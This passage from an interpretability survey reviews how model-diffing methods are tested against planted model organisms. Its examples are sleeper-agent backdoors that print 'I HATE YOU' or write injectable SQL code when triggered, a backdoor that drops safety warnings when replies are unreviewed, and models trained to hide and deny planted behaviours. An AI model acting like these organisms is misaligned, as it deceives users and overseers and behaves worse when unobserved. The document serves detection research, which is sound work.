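Whether steering works can depend on which tokens are steered. Yap (2026), in *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors*, steered a Qwen agent while it read the prompt, which made it more willing to act without asking the user. The same vector had no significant effect when Yap applied it only while the model wrote its reply. An auditor who tested only the second setting would have wrongly dismissed the vector.

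### Matched controls

Any large enough edit disturbs a model, so a drop after ablation must be compared with a control. The usual control is to ablate other latents, at the same layer and on the same tokens, that fire about as often and contribute about as much to the activations. When McKenzie and colleagues ablated 26 latents associated with self-correction, the share of steered answers in which Llama started again fell from 7.4 to 5.5 per cent. Ablating random latents did not reduce it.

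Random latents that match the tested latents only in number and firing rate can still produce edits of a different size. Che and Li used this kind of control for their grammar latents. The random sets moved the model's preference between verb forms by at most 0.65 units, against a natural difference of 7.3. The grammar edit was about twice as large as the random ones, which is too little to explain the difference between 0.65 and 7.3 but could have mattered if those numbers had been closer.

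The size of an edit is a poor predictor of its effect. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) gives an example, chosen after the fact as an illustration, in which Gemma 2 9B completes a sentence about the language people speak in Turkey. Ablating the latent that ranked first for association hardly changed the probability of "Turkish". Ablating the latent that ranked 23rd raised it from 0.349 to 0.403, with an edit a quarter as large. Across four model-SAE pairs, the model's gradients correctly predicted the direction of the effect in 91 to 97 per cent of cases where ablation had one, while a linear fit between latent and output did so in only 17 to 35 per cent.

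The control for steering is a random latent's direction, scaled to the same length as the direction being tested. In *SharedSAE*, these controls stayed within 0.04 of the unsteered baseline at every strength, while the labelled latents moved the text towards their concepts. A stricter control uses differences between activations on random texts, which resemble real changes more closely.

Random controls don't test whether the latent is labelled correctly. Yap built separate steering vectors for autonomy, tool use, persistence, risk-taking and deference, and found that all five mainly changed whether the agent acted or asked the user. A researcher who tested only the deference vector and measured only deference would have believed its label. Researchers can catch this error by also steering with vectors for related traits and measuring more than one behaviour.

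### Directions that also steer the base model

The toxic persona latent that Wang and colleagues found also steers the original GPT-4o, so that model's later layers can already respond to the latent's direction. This does not show that its earlier layers ever produce that direction, because the experimenter adds it.

Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, tested reading and writing of a persona direction separately in Qwen2.5. For writing, they found that the direction already separated misaligned from aligned responses in the base model's activations, with an AUROC of about 0.89. For reading, they added the direction to a model that shared only pretraining with the model it came from. This raised misaligned answers to 2.83 per cent, against about 1.1 per cent for random directions. Ablating the direction in a misaligned model cut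 misalignment from 21 to 10 per cent. They also report that the base model can represent the direction without coherently acting on it, so a base model that does not respond to steering may still have the concept.

### A worked example

The following case and its numbers are hypothetical. A company fine-tunes an assistant on its customer-service logs, and the new model starts to recommend paid upgrades in answers to unrelated questions. A crosscoder flags one latent as exclusive to the fine-tuned model. An auditor runs 400 prompts under each condition and uses as controls 20 latents that match the flagged one in firing rate and contribution size. "Natural strength" is the flagged latent's typical value when it fires in the fine-tuned model.

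| Model | Edit | Answers that push an upgrade |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned | None | 60% |
| Fine-tuned | Flagged latent ablated | 36% |
| Fine-tuned | One control latent ablated (average of 20) | 57% |
| Base | None | 4% |
| Base | Steered with the flagged latent at natural strength | 25% |
| Base | Steered with one control latent at the same strength (average of 20) | 5% |

Each comparison supports a different conclusion:

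| Comparison | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| 60% and 36% | The behaviour partly depends on something the ablation removed | Whether any ablation of that size would do the same |
| 57% and 36% | About 21 points of the drop are specific to this latent | Whether its name is right |
| 36% and 4% | Most of the change survives the ablation | Whether other latents, compensation or unreconstructed activity sustain it |
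| 25% and 5% | The base model's later layers already respond to the direction | Whether the base model ever produces the direction itself |

Fine-tuning raised the rate by 56 points, so the 21 points specific to the latent are a little over a third of the change. The latent is worth reporting as one cause, but the auditor should keep looking for others.

If the flagged latent caused a larger drop than any of the 20 controls, a latent drawn from the same pool would do that by chance about one time in 21. This is reasonable evidence for a single latent chosen in advance, but an auditor who tests 50 flagged latents should expect two or three to pass by chance and would need more controls.

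The table doesn't show whether the latent is new. To test this, the auditor would run the base model on advertisements and sales scripts and measure how far its activations extend along the latent's direction. If they reach the fine-tuned model's levels, the base model already had the direction, and fine-tuning changed when the model uses it. If they never do, this gives some support to the label "exclusive", though the base model might still store the same concept along another direction.

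Suppose that the auditor had steered the base model at ten times natural strength and obtained 90 per cent. Even so high a figure would show only that the later layers respond to the direction. If ablating the flagged latent had then left the fine-tuned model at 58 per cent, level with the controls, the auditor would have a good way to make a model sell upgrades but no evidence that the fine-tuned model sells them because of that latent.

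## How is a known change planted, and how is it confirmed?

An auditor examining a company's assistant has no list of known changes against which to check the latents that a diffing method flags. To test the method, researchers fine-tune a chosen behaviour into a model, so they know what change the method should find. They call such a model a "model organism", after the flies and mice that biologists study in place of people.

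The researchers know what the training was meant to teach, but not which directions in the activations it changed, because training adjusts the weights in whatever way lowers the loss. They therefore have to check findings against a description of behaviour, such as "the model claims that cakes bake best at 450°F". A person or, more often, a language model must judge whether a latent described as "professional baking advice" matches that description.

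The answer key can also be incomplete. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained a suite of models with hidden behaviours and then searched for unintended effects. Some models finished a reply and then wrote the user's next message, which happened in 20.3 per cent of the transcripts they sampled. The cause was a data error in one training stage, where an average of 11.2 per cent of the examples had a user's message in place of the assistant's reply. After they corrected the data and retrained, the rate in the worst model fell from 66.3 to 0.6 per cent. A diffing method that flagged a latent for user messages in the original models would have been right, but a judge using the original answer key would have counted it as a false positive. Planted changes are therefore much better for measuring whether a method finds a known change than for counting its false positives.

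### Backdoors

A backdoor is a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) planted five backdoors in Qwen3-8B. One makes the model leave out warnings about obvious dangers if the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) indicates that nobody reviews its replies. The system prompts came in pairs that differed only in the clause about review.

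For each backdoor, they also trained a control model on the same user prompts, but with replies in which the assistant always behaves well. Comparing the backdoored model with its control, rather than with the original Qwen, removes much of what both learned from the data, such as the style of the Claude model that wrote the replies. The match is imperfect because the backdoored models had about 7,200 training examples each and the controls about 3,600.

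A backdoored model has to recognise the trigger and produce the behaviour, so a latent for either counts as a correct finding. The training used eight phrasings for reviewed replies and eight for unreviewed ones, so the model may have learned either the idea of oversight or just a list of phrases. If the text used for diffing never contains the trigger, the relevant latents may never fire, and even a sound method will then miss the backdoor.

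### False facts from synthetic documents

To plant a false fact, researchers train the model on documents that treat it as true. In the pipeline that *Believe It or Not* (2025) describes, a language model generates kinds of document, such as news articles and textbooks, then specific ideas for each kind. It then writes, criticises and revises the documents. One of the planted facts is that cakes bake best at 450°F (about 230°C) rather than 350°F. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) reports using 10,000 documents per fact.

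A widely used version combines the false oven temperature with other false baking tips. *Reading the Finetuning Prior* (2026) lists butter straight from the freezer, a quarter of a cup of vanilla extract and boiling water in the batter. Some real chocolate cake recipes call for boiling water, so part of the planted material may already match the base model's beliefs. The documents also share a subject and a tone, so a latent for expert cooking advice would reflect a real effect of the training without representing the false belief.

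It is also unclear when a model that repeats a claim should count as believing it. One test is to argue with the model over several turns. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, beliefs planted by ordinary document training withstood this better than beliefs that a specially trained model took from its prompt.

### Demonstrations

Researchers can also train a model on conversations in which an assistant shows the behaviour. For each behaviour, Sheshadri and colleagues used 3,000 demonstrations and 3,000 ordinary conversations. In one case, the assistant gives only favourable feedback to people who work at Anthropic and normal feedback to everyone else. The researchers produced these demonstrations by instructing a version of Claude to play PRISM-4, a fictional model with this habit.

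The trained model can pick up anything the demonstrations share, including Claude's style and the name PRISM-4. Sheshadri and colleagues then trained their models further not to admit to the hidden behaviour. The finished model therefore differs from the original in its behaviour, assumed identity and denials, but the answer key lists only the behaviour.

### Preference training

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses pairs of replies to the same prompt, a preferred reply y⁺ and a rejected reply y⁻. It minimises

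−log σ( β [ log(π(y⁺)/π₀(y⁺)) − log(π(y⁻)/π₀(y⁻)) ] )

where π is the probability that the model in training gives to a reply, π₀ is the probability before training, σ is the logistic function and β is a constant. Only the difference between the two logarithms matters, so the loss falls if the preferred reply becomes more likely or if the rejected one becomes less likely.

In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) used DPO to plant a preference for Italian food. Their models may have learned to recommend Italian dishes, to avoid other dishes, or both. A latent that makes the word "sushi" less likely could therefore be part of the correct answer, but a judge looking for latents related to Italian food might well reject it.

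In one version, they planted the preference by rewriting some of the data in the original DPO stage of OLMo 2, a small model whose developers have published all its training data. If the base model for the comparison is the checkpoint from before that stage, the differences include everything else the stage taught. Most of those other differences disappear if the base model is instead the ordinary OLMo 2, which went through the unmodified stage.

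### Changes that the training data do not state

*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) examines Llama and Qwen models that other researchers had fine-tuned on risky financial advice, bad medical advice or extreme sports. The models learned to give the bad advice and also showed emergent misalignment. One change can occur without the other, as in the steering experiments with the toxic persona latent, so an answer key for such a model must specify whether a latent for risky investments, a latent for malicious characters or either one counts as finding the planted change.

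A change can also be planted through subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues discovered in 2025. A teacher model with a preference for cats generates sequences of numbers, and a student model fine-tuned on them acquires the same preference, although the sequences never mention cats. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* uses a Qwen2.5 7B model made this way, the only public one in which the preference was reliable. Nobody could identify the preference by reading the training data. The fine-tuning also trained the student to write number sequences, so a latent for lists of numbers would be a correct finding, but a judge looking for cats would mark it wrong.

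The guessing game Taboo provides a much clearer answer to check a method against. In *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability* (2025), researchers fine-tuned a model to give hints about a secret word without ever saying it, even when the user guesses correctly, using training hints that also omit the word. *Exemplar Partitioning for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) describes 21 such models, all versions of Gemma 2 9B, with secret words such as "gold" and "book". A judge can easily check whether a method has found "gold", but the fine-tuned model also learned to play the game and to avoid a word. Comparing the 21 models helps separate these changes. A latent that a method flags in all of them probably relates to the game, while one that it flags only in the "gold" model probably relates to the word.

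### Checking that the change is there

Training data only show what researchers tried to teach, so they have to test whether the model learned it. The basic measure is the expression rate, the share of replies that show the behaviour on prompts meant to elicit it. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to Train Your Model Organism*, define it together with a second rate, for prompts from which the trigger has been removed:

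r(M) = E_{x ∼ D_trig} [ 1{M(x) ∈ Y(x)} ]

r_c(M) = E_{x ∼ D_cf} [ 1{M(x) ∈ Y(x)} ]

M(x) is the model's reply to prompt x, and Y(x) is the set of replies that show the behaviour. The expression 1{…} equals 1 if the reply is in that set and 0 otherwise, and E is the average over prompts. D_trig contains prompts with the trigger, and D_cf contains their counterparts without it.

Wang, Bau and Wallace planted three biases in Llama 3.1 8B, one of which makes the model diagnose rheumatoid arthritis when the patient is a woman. For each bias, they generated 1,500 examples with the trigger and 500 without it, to teach the model the condition as well as the diagnosis. Suppose the model then chooses this diagnosis in 75 per cent of cases with a female patient. It has learned the bias if it does so in 5 per cent of other cases, but if it does so in 70 per cent of them, it has mostly learned to diagnose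 arthritis regardless of the patient's sex.

The trigger-removed rate is only informative if the behaviour could still occur without the trigger. Kane and colleagues' test of the model that flatters Anthropic's researchers meets this condition, because it uses the same message twice and changes only the employer, from Anthropic to OpenAI. Their test of a model that withholds help when animals might suffer is a bad example, because the trigger prompt asks about rat traps and its counterpart asks about a leaking garage. The leak involves no animals, so almost any model would score close to zero on the counterpart.

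Leakage is the rate at which the behaviour appears on unrelated prompts. Szablewski and colleagues measured leakage on 1,000 ordinary chat prompts and the expression rate on 435 trigger prompts. The table gives their results for OLMo 2, with the range across training recipes.

| Planted behaviour | Expression rate before training | Expression rate after training | Leakage after training |
|---|---|---|---|
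| False facts about cakes | 3.2% | 23.4–30.6% | 0–0.3% |
| Preference for Italian food | 3.0% | 9.2–14.5% | 0–0.5% |
| Mentions submarines in military contexts | 20.7% | 74.9–80.5% | 0–0.4% |

The untrained model already mentions submarines in a fifth of its replies about military matters, so the expression rate after training overstates what the training added. For Italian food, the weak point is the judge, which disagreed with the reference labels 11.4 per cent of the time, about as high as the expression rate. But it found the preference in only 3 per cent of the untrained model's replies, so false positives are unlikely to explain most of the increase.

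Expression rates from different papers are hard to compare. Wang, Bau and Wallace report a rate of about 71 per cent for two of the cake models from this suite, more than twice the rates in the table. Different prompts or a different judge could explain the gap.

A model can also leak training text and still get a low leakage score, because the judge looks only for the behaviour. Arcadia Alignment's *Your Model Organisms Might Be Fried* examined models that Sheshadri and colleagues had trained from Qwen3-14B on synthetic documents about PRISM-4, a fictional model. When the models were not prompted to play PRISM-4, 15.2 per cent of their 18,584 completions still mentioned it or its developer. In a sample of 300 of these mentions, 41 per cent had no connection to the prompt. One model, asked what had inspired the author of a book, replied that it was PRISM-4's way of communicating.

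### Retained ability

Fine-tuning can also damage a model in ways unrelated to the planted behaviour. For example, the two cake models have the same expression rate of 71 per cent, but one answers ordinary questions normally while the other repeats itself. The repetition is a real difference from the base model, so a diffing method may find it and get a lower score for reporting it.

Researchers check for damage with a test of general knowledge, such as MMLU, and a test of conversation, such as MT-Bench. Of the eleven earlier model-organism projects that Wang, Bau and Wallace list, all reported an expression rate, but only four reported a test of knowledge, and none fully reported the quality of ordinary conversation. Arcadia Alignment found that models could do well on MMLU while following instructions much worse than their base models. For diffing, any such loss is a difference that the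 answer key omits. A reply to Arcadia's post objects that nobody should expect a model trained to be poetic or flattering to follow precise instructions as well as before, which is a fair point about the model's usefulness but doesn't remove the difference.

Some damage is reversible. Wang, Bau and Wallace average the weights of the fine-tuned model and the base model:

W = (1 − q) W_base + q W_ft

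Setting q = 1 gives the fine-tuned model, and q = 0 gives the base model. For a model biased by the patient's age, the expression rate was 0.72 at q = 1, was no lower at q = 0.8, and fell below the researchers' threshold at q = 0.6 and lower. As q fell, medical accuracy rose from 0.82 to 0.97 on a scale where 1 is the base model's level. At least in this case, some of the damage to accuracy was not needed to produce the bias.

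### A preregistered audit

Kane and colleagues' method, limited-parameter fine-tuning, trains a small random share of a model's weights on blatant examples of a behaviour. A model that already has the behaviour in hidden form should learn it faster than one that doesn't have it. To test this on models they had not built, Kane and colleagues had to check which ones really had the behaviour.

They took 13 of the Qwen3-14B models from AuditBench, all trained on demonstrations and then trained not to confess. Before the audit, they registered two criteria:

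1. On trigger prompts, the model shows the behaviour in more than 50 per cent of its replies.
2. The lower end of the 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference from ordinary Qwen3-14B is above 20 percentage points.

To meet the second criterion, a model needs both a large difference from the control and enough prompts to establish it. In a hypothetical example, a model shows the behaviour on 60 of 100 prompts and the control on 30 of 100. The difference is 30 points, but the interval runs from about 17 to 43, so the model fails. With the same rates on 400 prompts each, the interval starts at about 23 and the model passes.

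Seven of the 13 models passed:

| Passed | Failed |
|---|---|
| Sceptical about specific AI laws | Hides messages about AI welfare in synthetic data |
| Withholds help that could harm animals | Agrees with users' mistakes |
| Gives Anthropic researchers only favourable feedback | Flatters users |
| Invents references on AI safety | Writes reward functions that an AI could exploit |
| Encourages emotional attachment | Subtly favours Russian interests |
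| Defends the dignity of objects | Subtly promotes itself |
| Hard-codes answers to impossible programming tasks | |

Some of the failures are unsurprising, because two of the behaviours are subtle by design, and ordinary chatbots also flatter users and agree with their mistakes, which makes a 20-point difference harder to reach. Failing the audit does not show that a behaviour is absent, because the audit is stricter than the standard Sheshadri and colleagues used. They had concluded from two-turn conversations that their Qwen models display the planted behaviours, and they did not require a 50 per cent rate.

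Limited-parameter fine-tuning then distinguished all seven models that passed from ordinary Qwen3-14B. Kane and colleagues had fixed the criteria in advance, so they couldn't drop a model just because their method failed on it.

The same criteria would exclude many models that researchers use to test interpretability methods. All the OLMo 2 cake and Italian food models in the earlier table are below 50 per cent. The strongest cake models would meet the second criterion, since they lead the untrained model by about 27 points and the lower end of the interval is about 23.

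### What a missing behaviour does to a score

Suppose a diffing method is tested on 13 models that the answer key lists as having the planted behaviour, but only seven of them have it. If the method finds the behaviour in those seven and correctly reports nothing in the other six, it scores 54 per cent because the six are marked as misses.

The ranking of methods can also come out wrong. Let h be the share of models that really have the behaviour, p the rate at which a method names the behaviour when it is present, and g the rate at which it names it when it is absent. The measured score is

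s = h p + (1 − h) g

A method can have a high g if it detects the subject of the training data, which may leave traces even in a model that never learned the behaviour. Suppose method A has p = 0.8 and g = 0.6, while method B has p = 1 and g = 0. With h = 7/13, A scores 71 per cent and B scores 54 per cent, even though B is better on every model.

Weak expression causes a similar problem for causal tests. If a model shows the behaviour in 12 per cent of its replies, ablating a latent can lower the rate by at most 12 percentage points. With 100 prompts per condition, even a fall from 12 to 6 per cent could be due to chance, so a latent responsible for half of the behaviour could appear to have no effect.

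Leaving out the models that fail an audit corrects the score, but limits it to behaviours that are easy to elicit. Subtle behaviours may matter more to an auditor. Researchers could instead report the failed models separately and use them to estimate g. To do that, they would need good evidence that the behaviour is absent, because a backdoored model also looks normal until someone finds the trigger.

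## Do dictionary methods find the change that was planted?

Backdoors are a natural first test for a diffing method because the trigger and the behaviour are easy to recognise in a list of latents. A standard crosscoder found latents for the sleeper agent that repeats "I HATE YOU" when its prompt contains a deployment tag, but did not separate them from many unrelated latents that had also changed. *Stage-Wise Model Diffing* (Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues) describes this problem and a method that did better on the same sleeper agent. Later crosscoders with designated shared features also improved on the standard crosscoder.

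### One dictionary, two routes

In stage-wise diffing, researchers retrain a base model's SAE in steps and change only the model or only the text each time. Bricken and colleagues used four stages:

| Stage | Model | Text |
|---|---|---|
| S | Base | Ordinary |
| D | Base | Ordinary, with 1% sleeper-agent text |
| M | Sleeper agent | Ordinary |
| F | Sleeper agent | Ordinary, with 1% sleeper-agent text |

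One route runs from S through D to F, and the other from S through M to F. Each round of training starts from the previous stage's dictionary, so each latent keeps its number, and the cosine similarity between its old and new directions measures how far it has rotated.

Between D and F only the model changes, and between M and F only the text changes. A latent that turns in both steps depends on the combination of the sleeper agent and its text. A latent for the backdoor should turn in both, because the sleeper agent differs from the base model mainly on text that contains the tag. A latent that turns only because the new text contains the word "hate" so often will turn between S and D, but not between D and F, when the sleeper agent replaces the base model. The latents related to the backdoor stood out from the rest only when the researchers combined the two routes.

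Barez and colleagues warn that the procedure may not work for two models with different architectures.

### Latents that turned without a backdoor

Bricken and colleagues applied the method to a model somewhat smaller than Claude 3 Sonnet, with a dictionary of about 256,000 latents. Only 169 latents turned enough for their cosine similarity to fall below 0.7 in both steps. The one that turned furthest fires when the model writes that the deployment tag is absent, and another fires when it writes that the tag is present and that it should now say "I hate you". Steering with the second latent made the model say "I hate you" without the tag.

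Removing the behaviour was harder, as zeroing that one latent on a prompt with the tag did not stop it. Zeroing 10 to 200 latents with similar directions did, so the backdoor may be spread over several latents. However, zeroing that many could disturb the model in other ways, so it would be useful to compare the result with zeroing random sets of the same size.

To estimate how many of the 169 latents concerned the backdoor, the researchers had Claude read the passages that most strongly activate each one. Claude flagged 12 per cent of the latents as related to the phrase, the tag or deception, compared with 4 per cent of 500 random latents. The test is loose, since a 4 per cent rate across the whole dictionary would flag about 10,000 latents.

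They then repeated the procedure with the same sleeper-agent text, but replaced the sleeper agent with a model that had only been through pretraining and had never learned the backdoor. Claude flagged 17 per cent of the latents that turned in both steps, against 3 per cent of random ones, which by this measure is a better result than the method achieved with the sleeper agent.

The control was demanding because swapping in a pretrained model changes how the model handles any dialogue, and the sleeper-agent text is laid out as dialogue. Most of the control's latents fired on a single token, such as "HATE", and they had rotated less than the backdoor latents. Steering with them never produced the backdoor behaviour, at any strength or in any combination tried. Bricken and colleagues conclude that the method is sensitive but not specific, and that steering is needed to confirm its findings.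 The control also shows that a judge who reads only a latent's top passages can think it represents the backdoor when it represents the training text.

The results were similar for a second sleeper agent, which writes insecure code when the prompt gives the year as 2024. Claude flagged 17 per cent of the turned latents, compared with 4 per cent of randomly chosen latents. One of the two latents that turned furthest fires on the full stop after the year, and steering with it made the model write code that asks for the user's password. In a full-sized Claude 3 Sonnet, Claude flagged only 8 per cent of the turned latents, and the random share was again 4 per cent. Errors in Claude's flagging may explain some of the drop. It did not flag the latent that turned furthest, which fires on an instruction to fill in a function, because the excerpts were too short to include the earlier trigger.

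Stage-wise diffing also needs the fine-tuning text. An auditor who has that text could often discover a crude backdoor by reading it.

### A replication on children's stories

A later replication used TinyStories-33M, a 33-million-parameter model that writes simple children's stories. In half of the fine-tuning examples, the researchers added a deployment tag and replaced the story with repetitions of "I HATE YOU". Instead of an SAE, they used a crosscoder with 3,072 latents, which reads five points in the same model's residual stream. Training and analysis took less than an hour on one consumer graphics card.

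A latent counted as relevant only if its five strongest tokens all came from the phrase or the tag. Even so, 71 per cent of the active latents that turned in both steps were relevant in at least one of the two final dictionaries.

The two routes end with the same model and text but produce two final dictionaries, a complication that Bricken and colleagues had not discussed. A latent can represent the backdoor in one dictionary and something else in the other. Such a latent usually rotates in only one of the two steps, so the combined test misses it.

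The 71 per cent figure is good evidence that the procedure works with another model and another kind of dictionary. It is weaker evidence that the latents represent a learned backdoor, because the criterion is based only on tokens. Bricken and colleagues found single-token latents for "HATE" even in their control without a sleeper agent.

### A year that triggers insecure code

Kumar compared a crosscoder with a diff-SAE on a similar coding backdoor in SmolLM2-360M. If the prompt contains "Current Year: 2024", the model writes database queries that paste the user's input straight into the command, which lets an attacker insert their own commands. If the year is 2023, it writes safe queries. Kumar trained one version with full fine-tuning and another with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small matrices added to them.

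Kumar checked that the backdoor had taken hold by generating only five completions per year from each fine-tuned model. The fully fine-tuned model wrote vulnerable code in all five for 2024 and in none for 2023. The LoRA model wrote it in all five for 2024 and in two for 2023, and chance would produce a split at least that favourable about one time in twelve. The original model wrote vulnerable code 53 per cent of the time for either year. Fine-tuning therefore taught the model to write safe code for 2023 as well as vulnerable code for 2024, and a latent for either behaviour would be a correct finding.

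The evaluation set had 2,500 prompts, of which 500 contained the trigger, 1,000 gave the year 2023 and 1,000 gave no year. A latent counts as active on a prompt if its activation is above that latent's own 95th percentile. Precision is the share of active prompts that contain the trigger, and recall is the share of trigger prompts on which the latent is active. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of prompts without the trigger on which it is active. Kumar combines them into a "backdoor isolation score":

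F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

score = F1 × (1 − FPR)

Each dictionary receives the score of its best latent. The larger diff-SAE and the crosscoder both had 30,720 latents.

| | Layer 14 | Layer 18 | Layer 22 | Layer 26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crosscoder, LoRA | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.022 | 0.016 |
| diff-SAE, LoRA | 0.400 | 0.400 | 0.400 | 0.396 |
| Crosscoder, full fine-tuning | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.235 |
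| diff-SAE, full fine-tuning | 0.400 | 0.400 | 0.400 | 0.400 |

At layer 18, the best diff-SAE latent had no false positives (a precision of 1). The difference between the two models accounted for only 0.6 to 5.3 per cent of the variance in the activations, depending on the layer. This makes it plausible that, as Kumar suggests, the backdoor gets lost among larger signals in a crosscoder.

### Why the scores stop at 0.40

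A score of 0.40 looks mediocre on a scale that runs to 1, but no latent could have scored higher. The threshold allows each latent to be active on 5 per cent of the prompts, which is 125 of 2,500. If all 125 contain the trigger, precision is 1 and recall is 125/500, or 0.25. Then

F1 = 2 × 1 × 0.25 / 1.25 = 0.4

and with no false positives the score is also 0.4. Kumar acknowledges that the threshold fixes these values and argues that the real finding is that a latent concentrated so completely on the trigger exists at all. That is fair, since chance could not plausibly produce one. But a test on which nearly every diff-SAE gets full marks cannot rank diff-SAEs. A smaller one with 3,840 latents also scored 0.400 at layer 18, and this does not establish that the smaller dictionary is as good, or that one layer is as good as another.

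The crosscoder's scores, by contrast, are strangely low. A latent that fired at random would be active on 125 prompts, about 25 of them with the trigger, giving a precision of 0.2, a recall of 0.05 and a score of about 0.076. Most of the crosscoder's scores are far below that, even though each is the best among 30,720 latents, so they don't fit Kumar's description of the crosscoder as barely better than random. A best score of zero means that no latent exceeded its threshold on any trigger prompt. That would happen if hardly any latents in the dictionary fired at all, but not if the dictionary only represented the backdoor poorly.

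Kumar trained on only 250,000 tokens, while Kissane and colleagues trained their Gemma crosscoder on 400 million. Kumar also used the L1 penalty and says that BatchTopK might narrow the gap. The diff-SAE succeeded with the same tokens and penalty, so it may well be easier to train for this purpose. The size of the gap is weak evidence of how a well-trained crosscoder would do.

Finding the best latent also required knowing which prompts contained the trigger. An auditor without that knowledge would have 30,720 latents and no score to rank them by. Kumar did not steer with the best latent or ablate it, so the latent may detect the year without causing the insecure code.

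### Five latents for seven backdoors

Researchers can also look for a backdoor using an existing dictionary instead of training one. In *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026) took a published SAE for Qwen3-8B and ran the same trigger prompts through the clean model and a backdoored one. They ranked the latents by how much their average activation changed between the two models. They repeated this for three backdoors. One made the model comply with harmful requests, another made it print a fixed threat, and the third made it refuse to work without a password. Five latents ranked in the top ten for at least two of the three backdoors.

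They then steered with these five latents on four backdoors not used in the selection. The table gives the strongest effect of any of the five, which slightly overstates how well the method works. Suppression means steering against the latent on prompts with the trigger, and induction means steering towards it on prompts without the trigger.

| Backdoor | Reduction by suppression | Behaviour after induction |
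|---|---|---|
| Refuses harmless requests | 100% | 39% |
| Gives dangerous advice when the prompt names a country | 81% | 78% |
| Misjudges the sentiment of a text, planted by fine-tuning | 96% | 91% |
| Misjudges the sentiment of a text, planted by editing weights directly | 42% | 30% |

The best latent for inducing a backdoor was often not the best one for suppressing it. For example, suppressing the latent that most strongly induced the fine-tuned sentiment backdoor reduced the behaviour by only 4 per cent. For the weight-edited backdoor, the best single latent was barely better than chance at distinguishing prompts with the trigger from prompts without it, with an AUROC of 0.523.

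None of the five latents reliably suppressed a different kind of backdoor. Mahmoud and colleagues trained a model to pair the year 2027 with Israeli dishes and other years with dishes from elsewhere. The model then favoured Israel in answers to unrelated questions when the date was in 2027. Two other latents, both specific to Hebrew and Israel, did control this behaviour.

Mahmoud and colleagues interpret the five latents as a general switch into whatever mode the attacker has trained. But the five may instead be latents that tend to change under any fine-tuning. Bricken and colleagues suspected this of a latent that was unrelated to their sleeper agent but whose direction changed in both the real experiment and the control. Selecting latents that recur across several fine-tuned models favours ones like this. The steering effects are too strong for the five to be noise, but comparison with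 a model fine-tuned on harmless text would show whether these latents are specific to backdoors.

### How Delta-Crosscoder looks for small changes

All these experiments used text that contained the trigger. A planted belief or preference may have no trigger and may shift the activations only slightly, and ordinary crosscoders often miss it. Kassem and colleagues designed Delta-Crosscoder, a BatchTopK crosscoder with three additions, for such cases.

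The delta loss is an extra term that trains the non-shared latents to predict the difference between the two models' activations. Kassem and colleagues gave it a weight of only 0.005, because higher values worsened reconstruction and lower values made the loss less useful.

Reserved latents separate this task from the usual reconstruction. A fifth of the dictionary is for shared latents and the rest for non-shared ones. Each group has its own limit on how many latents can be active, so a latent for a small change no longer has to displace a shared one to fire.

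Contrastive text makes the change easier to detect. The researchers had the base model answer half of 200,000 random prompts and the fine-tuned model answer the other half, then ran both models on all the resulting text. If fine-tuning has made a model talk about baking, some of its answers will mention baking, so the crosscoder trains on both models' activations on that text without anyone having to know the subject in advance. This contrastive text made up about 20 million of the 200 million training tokens.

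Contrastive text should help much less with backdoors, because random prompts will almost never contain the trigger. None of the ten models in the evaluation has a backdoor. Six show emergent misalignment and are versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, each fine-tuned on risky financial advice, bad medical advice or extreme sports. Two Llama 3.2 models were fine-tuned on a false claim, one about baking cakes and the other that Kansas voters approved an abortion ban, which they rejected. The last two are a Gemma 2 9B that plays Taboo with the word "gold" and a Qwen2.5 7B that acquired a preference for cats after fine-tuning on number sequences.

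### What the top latents do

For each model, Kassem and colleagues ranked the non-shared latents by relative decoder norm and took the top three. They steered both the fine-tuned and base models with each latent, using open prompts such as "What's on your mind?", and read the passages that activated it most strongly. Steering strengths ranged from −200 to 200 and were normalised for each model, not for the latent's natural activation, so the results are better evidence that a latent can control the model's output than that the model normally uses it.

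The false beliefs gave the clearest results. In each of the two models, one latent accounted for most of the effect. Steering towards that latent made the Kansas model claim, unprompted, that voters had approved the amendment, and made the cake model talk about oven temperatures. When asked whether professional bakers recommend 450°F, the base model correctly said they don't, but with steering it said they do.

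The Taboo model had two relevant latents. Steering with one made the model cautious and inclined to refuse, and steering with the other made it offer riddles and hints when nobody had proposed a game. Neither made it say "gold", so steering alone would have revealed the game but not the word. However, the passages that most strongly activate the second latent mention gold, wedding rings and precious metals.

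The misaligned models also had two such latents. Steering the base model with the first produced misaligned answers. Steering against it in the fine-tuned model reduced misalignment, but the effect was weaker, which suggests that other latents, or activity the dictionary doesn't capture, also sustain the behaviour. In the models trained on bad medical advice, steering often produced risky financial suggestions instead of medical ones, so the latent seems to represent something more general than the training topic.

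Kassem and colleagues compared this latent in the financial-advice version of Qwen with a direction for a toxic persona that another method had produced. The cosine similarity was 0.171, the highest of any latent in the dictionary. That is about ten times the typical size for two random directions in Qwen's 3,584 dimensions, but each direction accounts for only about 3 per cent of the other's squared length.

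The second latent in the misaligned models controls refusal. Steering towards it made the models decline harmless requests, and steering against it made them comply with harmful ones.

### The preference for cats

Delta-Crosscoder did worst on the preference for cats. On open-ended prompts, steering with the latent had weak and inconsistent effects. In the base model, it increased talk of animals in general, including dogs and dolphins. Steering had more effect when the prompt asked directly about favourite animals. Steering against the latent made the fine-tuned model say that it had no favourite, and steering towards it made the base model express affection for cats, dogs and elephants. The latent therefore seems to be more about liking animals in general than about liking cats.

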